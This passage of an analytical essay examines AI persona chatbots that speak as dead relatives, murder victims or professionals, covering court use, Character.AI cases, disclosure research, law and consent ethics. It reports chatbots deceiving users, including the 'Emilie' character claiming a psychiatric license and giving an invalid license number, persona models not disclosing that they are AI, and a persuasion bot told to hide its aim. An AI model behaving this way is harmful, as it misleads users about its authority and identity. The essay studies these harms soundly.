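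The strongest evidence that these chatbots comfort people is what users report. One woman in the study by Li and Lan felt guilty because, while her grandmother was suffering, she had thought that death might be better for her. After talking about it with the simulated grandmother, she said, "It felt like she was forgiving me. I know it is not real ..." When another woman tried to talk to a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend told her to move forward. Several users were afraid of wearing out the people around them, which they couldn't do to a chatbot.

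Krueger and Osler also suggest that users can treat the chatbot as a kind of fiction. That describes the guilty granddaughter quite well. She knew that her grandmother had not forgiven her, but she still felt real relief. She had little reason to check the chatbot's words against anything her grandmother had said.

S17 may also have treated her chatbot as a fiction at first. She compared it to a crutch that made her feel "as if Grandma is by my side". But when it mentioned the scarf, it was telling her something about her own childhood, and she wanted to know whether it was true. Treating the chatbot as fiction no longer protects a user at that point, and if it stays in character, it leaves her worse informed than before. A chatbot could provide most of the comfort without the false history, because sympathy and affection don't require new claims about the past.

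Dependence is another worry, which participants in both interview studies raised themselves, though those in the American study mostly worried about other people becoming dependent. One woman feared that her brother, who was still asking why their relative had done this to him, would keep questioning a chatbot forever because no answer would be enough. A chatbot could answer his question only by inventing the dead person's reasons. Li and Lan conclude that griefbots are neither therapeutic nor harmful in themselves, and that they seem safest when people use them alongside other relationships and remember that they are talking to a chatbot. This is sensible advice, but nobody has followed users for long enough to test it.

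### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the court

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, during a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing on May 1, 2025, where victims' families may address the judge, an AI likeness of Pelkey spoke in a video his family had made (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*).

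The figure on the screen introduced itself as an AI version of Pelkey. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written those words. Although the figure wasn't a chatbot in the ordinary sense, since no language model made up its message and nobody could ask it anything, it still gave Pelkey a position he had never stated.

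While trying to write her own statement, Wales began thinking about what her brother would have said. She said she was not ready to forgive Horcasitas herself, and she asked the judge for the maximum sentence. This makes the script more credible in one respect, since she gave her brother a view she didn't share. She also knew him and his religious faith very well. But Pelkey could not have recorded any opinion about how the court should treat the man who killed him, so the script was her inference, even though the first person made it sound like his testimony.

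The judge, Todd Lang, said that he loved the video and heard the forgiveness as genuine. He told the family that although they wanted the maximum, they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", and he added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Lang seems to have understood that the words came from the family, but he still treated the absence of that request from Wales's script as a sign of what her brother wanted.

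Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecutors had requested. The message of forgiveness didn't obviously make him more lenient. It might have made him more sympathetic to the family, who were asking for the maximum, but his remarks don't show whether it did. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, filed a notice of appeal within hours. He told the Associated Press that the appeals court would probably consider whether the judge had improperly relied on the video.

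The label at the start identified the speaker as an AI system, but the fact that Pelkey's sister had written the message mattered more for judging it. A viewer who knew only about the AI could have thought that a program had analyzed Pelkey's messages to work out what he would say, which might seem more objective than a sister's opinion.

### Dead teenagers on Character.AI

Wales could at least explain whom she was speaking for and why. In October 2024, Drew Crecente got an automatic alert that his daughter's name had appeared online. Jennifer Ann Crecente had been murdered by a former boyfriend in 2006, when she was 18. Somebody had used her name and yearbook photo to make a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users create characters for others to talk to. Its profile described her as a video game journalist. She was never one, but her uncle, Brian Crecente, is well known in that field,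 so the person or program that wrote the profile may have confused the two.

The company deleted the chatbot after the family complained. Later that month, *The Telegraph* found chatbots on the same site that imitated two dead British teenagers: Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16. In 2025, lawyers for Megan Garcia found several that imitated her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide at 14 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, and Garcia was already suing the company over his death.

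It isn't known why strangers made most of these chatbots. Some may have meant them as tributes, and others were probably being cruel. In either case, the families hadn't agreed and had no control over what the chatbots said. Pelkey's relatives, by contrast, chose every word of a short script and were in the courtroom when it was played. On Character.AI, any visitor could ask a simulated Molly Russell about self-harm, or a simulated Jennifer Crecente about her murderer, and the model would write a new answer each time.

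These chatbots would have hurt the families even if they had stuck to the facts, because the families' main complaint is that a dead child's name and face were used at all. The invented details added to the hurt. For Jennifer Crecente's father, even a wrong profession, which a stranger might consider a small mistake, meant that the site was showing people somebody else under his daughter's name. The families also had little chance of finding out what the chatbots had said in private conversations, whereas anyone can read and dispute a false newspaper article. Relatives' rights in such cases depend on the law where they live.

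### "I forgive you"

A chatbot speaking as someone who has died might say "I forgive you" when that person never said so. If it speaks to a class as Anne Frank and forgives the Germans, every pupil may believe that she did. A teacher who notices the error can correct it fairly easily by opening the diary, but if a company offers the chatbot to thousands of schools, many teachers won't notice. Survivors and the relatives of other victims may also feel that a company has forgiven the murderers on behalf of somebody who had the right to refuse.

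If a chatbot speaks as the dead grandmother of a woman who feels guilty, the same sentence of forgiveness may do her some good. She is the only one listening, and she knows the chatbot isn't her grandmother. The sentence would do harm only if she later began to remember it as something her grandmother had thought. That false memory would be harder to correct than the mistake about Anne Frank, because there is no diary to check it against and nobody else knows what the chatbot said. It would also matter more if she told her family that her grandmother had forgiven them all.

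In court, the avatar's words are addressed to a judge who is about to decide how long a man will spend in prison. The defendant never agreed to take part in anyone's mourning. His lawyer can't ask the dead man what he meant, or whether he would still say it after hearing all the evidence. An avatar that demanded the maximum sentence would have been just as lifelike. Stacey Wales could have told the judge, "I haven't forgiven him, but I think my brother would have." The judge would have learned the same thing about Pelkey and known that the opinion was hers.

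## Does telling users it is an AI prevent false authority?

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the owner of the chatbot site Character.AI, over what a fictional character named "Emilie" had told a state investigator. Emilie's profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The company responds that it posts notices in every chat that the characters aren't real.

### A psychiatrist with an invented license

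The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the conversation. The investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked Emilie from many results. He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could do the assessment itself to see whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

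The chatbot also claimed a medical education at Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration in Britain. When asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania too, it said yes, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave an invalid license number.

Emilie was a fictional psychiatrist, so the chatbot didn't misrepresent a real person, but it did borrow the medical profession's authority. Most patients can't judge a psychiatrist's advice, so they rely on a license as a sign that somebody has checked the doctor's training.

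Pennsylvania based its case on an old law, the Medical Practice Act, rather than a new one about AI. The act bars anyone without a license from practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, or using a title such as "physician" to appear authorized. In its petition, the state argues that Character Technologies did these things through the character Emilie. Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, points out that the state sued only the company, although a user had created Emilie. The court may therefore have to decide whether a platform is responsible for what its users' characters claim.

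Character.AI told NPR that it doesn't comment on pending litigation, but it defended its notices. According to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), the company said it uses them to remind users that a character is not a real person and that they should treat everything the character says as fiction. In further notices, it tells users not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that someone who has been told an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

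That would be a strong argument against a patient suing for damages, because such a claim usually requires reasonable reliance, as it did in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada. It may matter less here, because the Medical Practice Act forbids people from falsely presenting themselves as licensed and lets a court order them to stop without proof that anyone was harmed. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) suggests that the defense may also be hard to sustain because Emilie's claims were so specific.

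However, the petition doesn't show that the chatbot fooled anyone. The investigator knew he was talking to a chatbot. Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many people took the character for a doctor. Many were presumably just playing out a story.

By June 2026 the state was seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. No ruling on the request appears to have been reported by early December.

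The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim* mentions other characters on the site, besides Emilie, that claimed to be licensed medical professionals. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, tested doctor characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, and all five gave a false Pennsylvania license number when prompted. On some sites, White had to write a description to create the doctor, so the results show what the products will do on request but don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such false claims.

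A user who reads both the notice and the profile might reasonably wonder which to believe, and would naturally ask the chatbot. The investigator did roughly this, and the chatbot's reply contradicted the notice when an honest answer would have been most useful. The user then has to weigh a general warning that everything is fiction against a direct answer to their own question.

Users also can no longer conclude that Emilie has no medical authority just because it is an AI. In January 2026, Utah began working with Doctronic, a system marketed as an AI doctor, to automate routine prescription renewals. As Athni describes, the product's notices state that it is unlicensed and doesn't practice medicine, and the state's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the program while it was reviewed. A patient who has heard of such programs could know that Emilie is software and still believe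 that Pennsylvania had approved it.

### Do models mention being an AI when they have a profession?

An operator might hope that the model itself will tell users it is an AI, without a notice. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested this on sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters and came from seven developers, including Meta, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

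Each model received one of six system prompts. Four gave it a human profession, one called it an AI assistant, and one was empty. Diep then asked four questions in a fixed order, first about how the model had acquired its knowledge and then about its reasoning and limits. Diep ran 50 conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which produced 19,200 replies. Another language model judged whether the tested model acknowledged being an AI in each reply, either directly or by describing its training or denying human experience.

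| System prompt | Replies that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The professions already differed widely in the first reply, with the models acknowledging being an AI 35.4 percent of the time as financial advisors and 3.8 percent of the time as neurosurgeons. One "neurosurgeon" described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It also discussed uncertainty and its own limitations, so a reader checking for overconfidence could have found the answer reassuringly modest.

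Diep tried only one wording for each profession, so these rates don't show that models are more honest about finance than about surgery. The neurosurgeon prompt also described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience, which gave the model more biography to act out. A reply that didn't mention AI wasn't necessarily a lie, because none of the four questions asked outright whether the speaker was an AI. Some AI companies' rules forbid their models to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks.

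Larger models weren't reliably more likely to disclose that they were AI. Average disclosure rates across the four professions ranged from 2.8 percent for one model to 74.2 percent for another, but the correlation between size and disclosure was weak (0.24, where 1 would be perfect) and could easily be chance. Rates differed by as much as 57 percentage points among models with 10 to 30 billion parameters. Something else about how developers build or train each model seems to matter more, but comparing finished models can't identify it. Diep didn't test the closed models behind many commercial products.

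A second experiment kept the neurosurgeon role and changed the instructions. With the original prompt, the models acknowledged being an AI in 22.7 percent of replies. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this to only 26.2 percent, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6 percent, so the models could evidently acknowledge being an AI while staying in the role. The effect varied a lot between models. One disclosed 89.5 percentage points more often, while another disclosed 8 points less often.

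Diep also replaced "You are" with "You are roleplaying as", and the rate at which the model disclosed that it was an AI fell to 12.4 percent. This bears on the defense that a character is only role-play, because telling the model that it is playing a role doesn't inform the user.

Assistants that aren't playing a character don't often say they aren't doctors either. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers to questions about mental health and found that 11 percent included a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one of the models included one in fewer than 2 percent of their answers. But 85 percent of the answers recommended consulting a professional, which is probably more useful to a worried person than a disclaimer. The same advice is misleading when a character claims to be that professional, as Emilie did when it offered an assessment and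 then said it could carry one out.

### Do notices change what people believe?

*Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three experiments on how notices about AI affect readers of AI-written science texts. Before reading an article on a subject such as climate change, participants saw a short notice about AI's strengths, its limitations or the basics of how it works. The type of notice had no effect on how credible they found the text, and only small, inconsistent effects on how they rated its author. In the third experiment, notices about AI's limitations and notices about its strengths both made the author seem more credible.

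Perhaps readers found the source more trustworthy because it admitted its faults. The researchers also excluded the many participants who couldn't recall what the notice had told them, but a company's customers will include people who skim such notices. The articles contained no errors, so readers who trusted them despite a warning weren't making a mistake. A fairer test of whether notices protect people would include false information.

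According to The Debrief, a study of science posts on Chinese social media found that labeling false posts as AI-generated made people find them more credible, and the effect persisted to some extent even among people with negative views of AI. The researchers suggest that people may distrust an AI's explanations but still accept claims that look factual or data-driven. If that is right, a label might do little to discredit a false but exact license number.

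Labels sometimes make people more skeptical. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,500 people in which public health messages lost credibility when readers learned at the start that an AI had been involved. Those readers also retained 17 percent less of the information. When readers learned about the AI only afterward, they trusted the institution behind the message less. So being open about AI hurts a health agency, but it hurts the agency more if somebody else reveals the AI later.

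These readers didn't suspect an AI until someone told them, because the messages looked professional and had no obvious faults. People talking to a chatbot usually already know it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. One group saw no label, and another saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout. In every group, 98 to 99 percent of participants said afterward that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

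The label made no practical difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it. People had noticed the label, since 97.8 percent recalled it correctly.

A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added, including which side to argue for, how to argue, and to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They thought of more counterarguments, and more of them recognized that someone had tried to persuade them. The researchers conclude that a notice works when it gives people information they don't already have.

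This study is the best evidence so far on notices in live conversation, but it concerns persuasion, and the chatbot did not pose as a doctor or a named expert. The instructions revealed several things at once. Learning that a campaign has told its chatbot to conceal its purpose would alarm most people, and a milder fact might have less effect. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages, whereas in real life some would have read the card and left. Even with the full warning, the chatbot was still half as persuasive as it was without one.

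*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) supports the same conclusion. When an interface exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics, people changed their beliefs less and thought much worse of the chatbot. However, their willingness to rely on its advice fell by only about half a standard deviation, while their belief in its good intentions fell by 0.84. So some people may follow advice from a source they have just learned to distrust. After participants learned the chatbot's real aims at the end of the study, their general trust in AI also fell, whether or not the interface had exposed its tactics, so dishonest chatbots may reduce trust in honest ones.

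### Four things a notice could convey

Telling users that a persona chatbot is an AI gives them only one of four facts they might need. In a hypothetical case, an operator builds a chatbot that speaks as Dr. Lind, a living nutrition researcher, without asking her.

| What the user needs to know | A way to say it | Where it can appear |
|---|---|---|
| This is an AI. | "You are chatting with an AI system." | A banner |
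| Dr. Lind did not authorize it. | "Dr. Lind has no connection with this chatbot." | A banner |
| The words are not hers. | "This summarizes chapter 4 of her book." | Beside the reply |
| The claim is a guess. | "She hasn't written about this diet. Going by her book, she might advise against it." | In the reply |

The usual notice, such as the "AI-generated" card in the British experiment, conveys only that an AI produced the text. Cursor's customers would have learned from it that "Sam" wasn't a person, but it would do little for Dr. Lind's readers, who can already see that they are using a chatbot. They might still think that she had approved the chatbot, that it was quoting her, or that she had considered the diet they asked about.

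Some notices do more than tell users they are dealing with an AI. Grammarly's notice, according to its owner's chief executive, denied any relationship with the experts whose names it used, although customers could easily miss it. An operator has little commercial reason to make such a denial prominent when the name attracts customers. If the person authorized the chatbot, as Mark Sewards did with AI Mark, a notice saying so is true but may make users more likely to think the chatbot's answers are that person's own.

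A banner can show whether the imitation is authorized, because that stays the same throughout a conversation. Whether the words are the person's own, and whether a claim is a guess, can change from one sentence to the next, so only the reply itself, or something attached to it, can show which parts come from the record.

Character.AI tries to avoid this difficulty with a notice telling users to treat everything as fiction. That works for someone who wants a story. But if Emilie says that constant tiredness can be a symptom of depression, the statement is true, and users who follow the notice would treat it as fiction along with the license number. Users who see that many replies are accurate have a reason to stop taking the notice seriously. Users must also sort the true statements from the false themselves, which is hard for people who came because they lacked the knowledge. Shi and DiFranzo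 cite a study by Virk and Liu in which business professionals struggled to find flaws in AI-generated analyses even with warnings and incentives to look.

A label on a guess is most useful when it includes something to check, such as the chapter the guess relies on. None of the experiments above tested whether such labels stop people from attributing invented views to a real person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result gives some reason for optimism, because the labels contain facts that users often don't know. But the mourners in Manning and colleagues' study often ignored the difference between a chatbot speaking as a grandparent and one speaking about a grandparent.

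### What the law requires in December 2026

Most disclosure laws deal with the first fact. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. It requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but it doesn't prescribe a particular design. The article also requires disclosure of deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video, so a text chatbot that speaks as a real person generally falls under only the chatbot rule. An operator could comply by labeling Dr. Lind's chatbot as an AI, without mentioning that she has nothing to do with it.

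California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes many griefbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it isn't one. By default, the operator must also send reminders to users it knows are minors at least every three hours during long conversations. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't have required a notice on Sam's email.

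China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, are broader because they cover AI-generated content as well as the systems that produce it. According to Shi and DiFranzo, providers must add visible labels in many cases and put identifying information in a file's metadata, platforms must check for these signs, and users must declare any AI-generated content they post. A label can therefore stay with a chatbot's answer when someone shares it elsewhere, unlike a banner in the original chat. But admissions candidates who read advice given in Zhang Xuefeng's name would still learn from the label only that an AI produced it, not who wrote it or whether he would have agreed with it.

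Some states instead forbid the false claim of authority. California's AB 489, also in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from putting letters such as "MD" or "RN" after a name and from using interfaces that falsely imply the user is dealing with a licensed clinician, according to Athni. Oregon bars AI systems from calling themselves nurses, and Tennessee bars them from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. These laws address what was wrong with Emilie more directly. A company might still argue that a chatbot clearly labeled as an AI doesn't imply that a human clinician is present, and the dispute would again be about how much a notice achieves.

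A New York bill would rule out that argument. Operators couldn't escape liability under the bill by telling consumers that the chatbot isn't human, and they could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state senate passed it on May 26, 2026, and Dechert reported in June that it was awaiting action in the Assembly. In Congress, the proposed CHATBOT Act would prohibit companies from implying that a chatbot holds a license in fields such as health care, law, accounting or insurance. According to Alston & Bird, it would also let affected individuals sue.

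Some states restrict AI therapy chatbots themselves. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Such a ban doesn't depend on users reading a disclosure, but it may also take away a chatbot that some people found helpful and that told them it was a chatbot.

Rules against claiming a false license are fairly easy to enforce because the state keeps a register. Pennsylvania could look up Emilie's license number and show that it wasn't valid. It is harder to show that a chatbot has invented Dr. Lind's opinion of a new diet. Someone would have to search her books and interviews, and she might have to say what she thinks. The law on names and likenesses determines whether she can stop the chatbot from using her name at all.

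## Whose consent is needed, and what does the law require?

Nobody asked Dr. Lind, the nutrition researcher, about the chatbot that speaks as her. She might object to any machine speaking as her, or to what this one says. Asking her permission would address the first objection but might not address the second, because a chatbot she authorized could still misquote her. If she had died, the operator couldn't ask her and would have to work out whether her family's permission was enough.

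### Who has to agree?

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a minimum standard for "digital duplicates", partial recreations of real people that can act without the person's direct control. They wanted conditions that most people could accept whatever their moral theory. They argue that you may make and use a duplicate if the person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use, the duplicate does at least a little good, people who deal with it know what it is, someone has taken suitable steps against harm, and the situation doesn't call for the real person. Consent is informed only if the person knows who is copying them and why. The person should also be able to try the duplicate before anyone else does, withdraw later, and hear about any planned change of use. Danaher and Nyholm think Daniel Dennett's digital double meets the standard.

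Danaher and Nyholm consider a duplicate acceptable if it meets all five conditions, but they don't claim that failing one necessarily makes it wrong. They allow, for instance, that researchers might have good reason to recreate a politician who died recently. They would drop the consent condition for people who died long ago, perhaps after about 70 years, as with copyright.

This time limit does not address accuracy. Anne Frank died in early 1945, so 70 years had passed well before the Anne Frank chatbot avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. Her claim to control her name may have faded by then, but a pupil who believed the chatbot would still have been misled. The standard covers accuracy mainly through its condition about harm, because Danaher and Nyholm count faulty representation among the risks that makers should reduce. They also think this condition is the hardest to meet, since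 anyone can copy a digital duplicate and use it elsewhere.

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) argues that the represented person's consent isn't enough. It distinguishes the data donor, whose messages and recordings go into the chatbot, from the data recipient, who holds that material after the donor's death, and the service interactant, who talks to the chatbot. In one invented case, a dying man named Henry secretly builds a chatbot of himself for his two adult children, without their consent, and pays for twenty years in advance. His son ignores it and gets a stream of reminders. His daughter finds the daily conversations exhausting and asks the company to shut the chatbot down, but the company refuses because its contract is with Henry.

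In another of their stories, Bianca uploads her dead grandmother's messages to a free chatbot service. While Bianca is cooking carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the chatbot suggests ordering it from a delivery company. Everyone living has agreed to the arrangement, but an advertiser is now using the grandmother's name to say something she would never have said.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want consent from both donors and users. They don't propose banning people from recreating relatives without the dead person's consent, partly because companies would struggle to verify it. Instead, they say companies should ask whoever uploads the data whether the dead person ever said how they wanted to be remembered. The question might make a thoughtful grandchild hesitate, but the person answering usually wants the chatbot and so has a reason to overlook any objections.

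*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) distinguishes first-party ghosts, which people create of themselves, from third-party ghosts, which somebody else creates, with authorization (in a will, for example) or without it. Knowing which kind a ghost is helps a lot in judging permission but only a little in judging accuracy. For example, a first-party ghost that writes new answers can invent opinions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his dead father, Fred, is a third-party ghost that can't do this because it answers only in exact quotations from what Fred left behind, though it can still quote him out of context.

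Nyholm has since joined a large group of ethicists who treat permission as one value among several. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) start from harm and proportionality, then give permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access different weights in different fields, such as medicine, teaching and entertainment. This suits the range of uses better than a single list, though it probably gives developers a less definite answer.

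### Can a chatbot wrong the dead?

Most people would think it wrong to make a dead pacifist recommend a war. It is harder to say whom it wrongs.

The case against posthumous wrongs goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because once it comes, we no longer exist. A harm has to happen to somebody. The dead pacifist feels no embarrassment at what the chatbot says, loses no friends over it and has no plans it could spoil. Effects on the living can explain our discomfort. His children are upset, listeners are misinformed, and we dislike the thought that someone may do the same to us.

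On the other side, people want some things to be true of the world, not just to have pleasant experiences. A friend who betrays you wrongs you even if you never find out, and the pacifist presumably wanted his work to count against war whether or not he was around to see it. In 1984 the philosopher George Pitcher explained how an event after someone's death could harm the person who was alive. He pointed out that if the world were destroyed during the next presidency, it would be true today that the current president is the second to last, though nothing would have traveled backward in time. A chatbot in 2026 could likewise make it true of the pacifist, while he was alive, that his name would end up serving the cause he opposed.

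Pitcher deals well with the timing. His example does less to explain why this is bad for the pacifist, since a president is no worse off for being second to last. To explain that, his side needs the idea that it is bad for you to have your deepest wishes defeated, even if you never know. The secret betrayal supports this idea, but a skeptic can reply that the betrayed friend is at least alive and might find out.

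Luciano Floridi and Carl Öhman instead compare the data a dead person leaves behind to a corpse, an approach that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska partly follow. Museums have a duty to treat human remains with respect, and Floridi and Öhman think that companies likewise must not use someone's digital remains purely for profit. This view explains quite well what is wrong with the carbonara advertisement, but it gives less guidance about a free chatbot that someone built out of admiration.

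The dispute over whether the dead can be wronged doesn't affect every decision. On either view, an invented position misleads whoever hears it, and a promise to a dying woman is a promise to a living person. The dispute matters most when a chatbot is accurate and clearly labeled, the relatives like it, and the dead person had said she never wanted one. Pitcher's side can say that using it wrongs her. Someone who agrees with Epicurus would need a general reason to honor such wishes, similar to the reason for honoring wills, which is that people live more easily if they can trust others to carry out their wishes after they die.

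### What consent has to cover

A scholar who wanted to give useful permission might write something like this:

"My former students may run a chatbot that explains my published books to students at the college. They may correct errors but may not present other people's ideas as mine. Nobody may charge for the chatbot or put advertising in it. My daughter may have its answers corrected or close the chatbot at any time, and it must close by December 31, 2031."

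Her first sentence limits the topics and the audience. Without a limit on topics, a persona can stray into other subjects, as Zhang Xuefeng's did when videos had him predicting exam questions. The audience matters because a chatbot that comforts one household may distress other people. According to Morris and Brubaker, friends and family had mixed reactions when Eugenia Kuyda publicly released a chatbot of her dead friend Roman. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) recounts that the parents of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang were outraged when fans made an AI video of him, which they said "exposed scars".

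The rule on updating exists because permission given once can end up covering something quite different. A company may change the model, or a relative may take over and add new material. Shi and DiFranzo, in their study of Zhang, distinguish between approving a reconstruction, approving a particular task and approving endless service. Several people in the discussions they collected objected to endless service even when they valued Zhang's advice. One contrasted burying him with keeping him at work for the living.

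Payment affects what the chatbot is likely to say, as the carbonara case shows. One commenter on Zhang asked whether his descendants should share any income from his ability. A family that receives a share has a reason to keep the chatbot popular, so perhaps somebody else should have the power to correct it.

Existing services tell people least about correction and closure. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, examined the public pages of 93 products: 53 for dead people, 17 for dead pets, and 23 that could supply a voice or personality for such uses. Information was thin on consent or authority for 82 of them, on how to object for 82, and on deleting or exporting the material for 77. They opened no accounts and sent no complaints, so some of these companies may have good procedures that only customers can see. But a sister who finds an unwelcome chatbot of her brother isn't a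 customer, so she can see only the public pages.

She shouldn't necessarily get a veto either. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving affected people standing to ask for notice, review, correction or the removal of particular material, without letting every claimant shut the whole thing down. That seems sensible when siblings remember a parent differently.

*Clones in the Machine* (Brooke, 2025) proposes "dynamic consent" for living people. Research participants would see on a dashboard when someone used their data, and could withdraw from future studies at any time. Brooke also points out that posting something publicly isn't the same as agreeing to a replica that goes on acting like you. Dynamic consent only works while the person can change their mind. After they die, someone else must be able to stop the replica, or it needs an end date.

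Private messages raise another difficulty because they always involve someone else. Wellyanto and colleagues used one author's private chats to build their imitation. They note that when a commercial assistant began connecting to people's message archives, the strongest public objection was that the other people in those conversations had never consented.

### Can someone agree in advance to opinions on later events?

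Morris and Brubaker expect a generative ghost to answer questions, in character, about events after the person's death. A person could agree to this while alive. Her agreement would permit someone to guess in her name, but it couldn't make the guess her opinion, because she never considered the question. In this respect it differs from signing a blank check, which commits her to whatever amount someone else fills in.

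A chatbot speaking as a dead person can leave open what that person would have thought of an election in 2030. The best argument for letting it guess comes from medicine. Many legal systems let patients appoint someone to decide for them if they become unable to, and that person is supposed to choose what the patient would have wanted. If we trust such guesses in matters of life and death, it seems odd to reject them in a chatbot. But doctors need a decision from somebody, while a chatbot is under no such pressure to answer. Everyone in the hospital room also knows that the proxy is making the decision, and nobody records it as the unconscious patient's own request.

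Relatives can't supply the missing consent either. Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents later made an AI version of him as part of their campaign for gun control, and the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in 2025. His parents had as good a claim as anyone to use his name, and they may well be right about what he would have said. But "nobody is ever completely predictable," as the classicist Kathleen Coleman said at a Harvard event that O'Grady reports. Joaquin would have been 25 by the time of the interview, and people change a lot between 17 and 25.

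A person can consent while alive to inferences about her views on later events, provided they are labeled as inferences. Someone who wants to be useful after her death could write down her principles, say how firmly she holds each one, and name the people she trusts to apply them. Those people would be giving their own opinions, with her approval.

### Speaking without permission

If nobody could speak as a real person without consent, powerful people would control much of what others say about them. Plato wrote long speeches for Socrates after Socrates died, and philosophy would be worse off without them. Historical novelists invent conversations, teachers argue as Hobbes or Marx, and satirists write confessions for politicians who would never agree to it.

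American law protects some harsh satire of this kind. In 1983, *Hustler* magazine printed a fake interview in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody. Falwell sued. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take the interview as describing real events, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the magazine.

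The British politician Alan Clark, who had published famously indiscreet diaries, had more success against a gentler parody. London's *Evening Standard* ran a spoof column called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". Although the column named the journalist who wrote it, a judge found in 1998 that a substantial number of readers would think Clark was the author, and ruled in his favor. In both cases a publication invented first-person words for a living public figure, and much depended on whether readers would believe them.

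People are more likely to believe a persona chatbot than a parody or a teacher playing Hobbes. The author of a parody chooses every line and can make the joke obvious throughout, but a chatbot writes new replies for each user, including people who don't realize it's a joke. It may be plainly satirical when one person asks "Falwell" about sin and sound serious when the next asks about tax policy. A teacher can also stop when a student looks confused, whereas a chatbot usually can't see the user.

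Danaher and Nyholm consider a private version of this defense, which holds that if you may throw darts at a picture of your boss on your bedroom door, you may also make a duplicate of your boss for the same purpose. They answer that a duplicate needs more of the boss's personal data and is hard to keep private. That answer is persuasive if you build the duplicate from your boss's emails, but less so if it is a text chatbot that you instruct in two sentences and delete an hour later.

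Some of Zhang's defenders argued that wealthy families can pay for advice about universities, so opposing his free persona meant opposing help for poorer families. This is a good reason to provide free advice, but a weaker reason to provide it under his name, unless his name draws families to it.

The defense of speaking as someone without permission is therefore strongest when the person was a public figure, the words comment on what they did, and the audience can tell who wrote them. It is weak when someone uses the name to sell a product, or recreates a private person who did nothing for the public to criticize. It also fails when listeners have to rely on the words. O'Grady reports that in September 2026 an Arizona appeals court upheld the conviction of Christopher Pelkey's killer but overturned the sentence, calling the trial court's reliance on the family's AI video a "fundamental error".

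### What the law covers

In much of the United States, little in the law stops people from making a free, text-only chatbot of someone without consent. The bioethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, quoted in ScienceNews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, overstates this when he says that "nothing legally currently stops people" from making a personalized language model of someone without consent.

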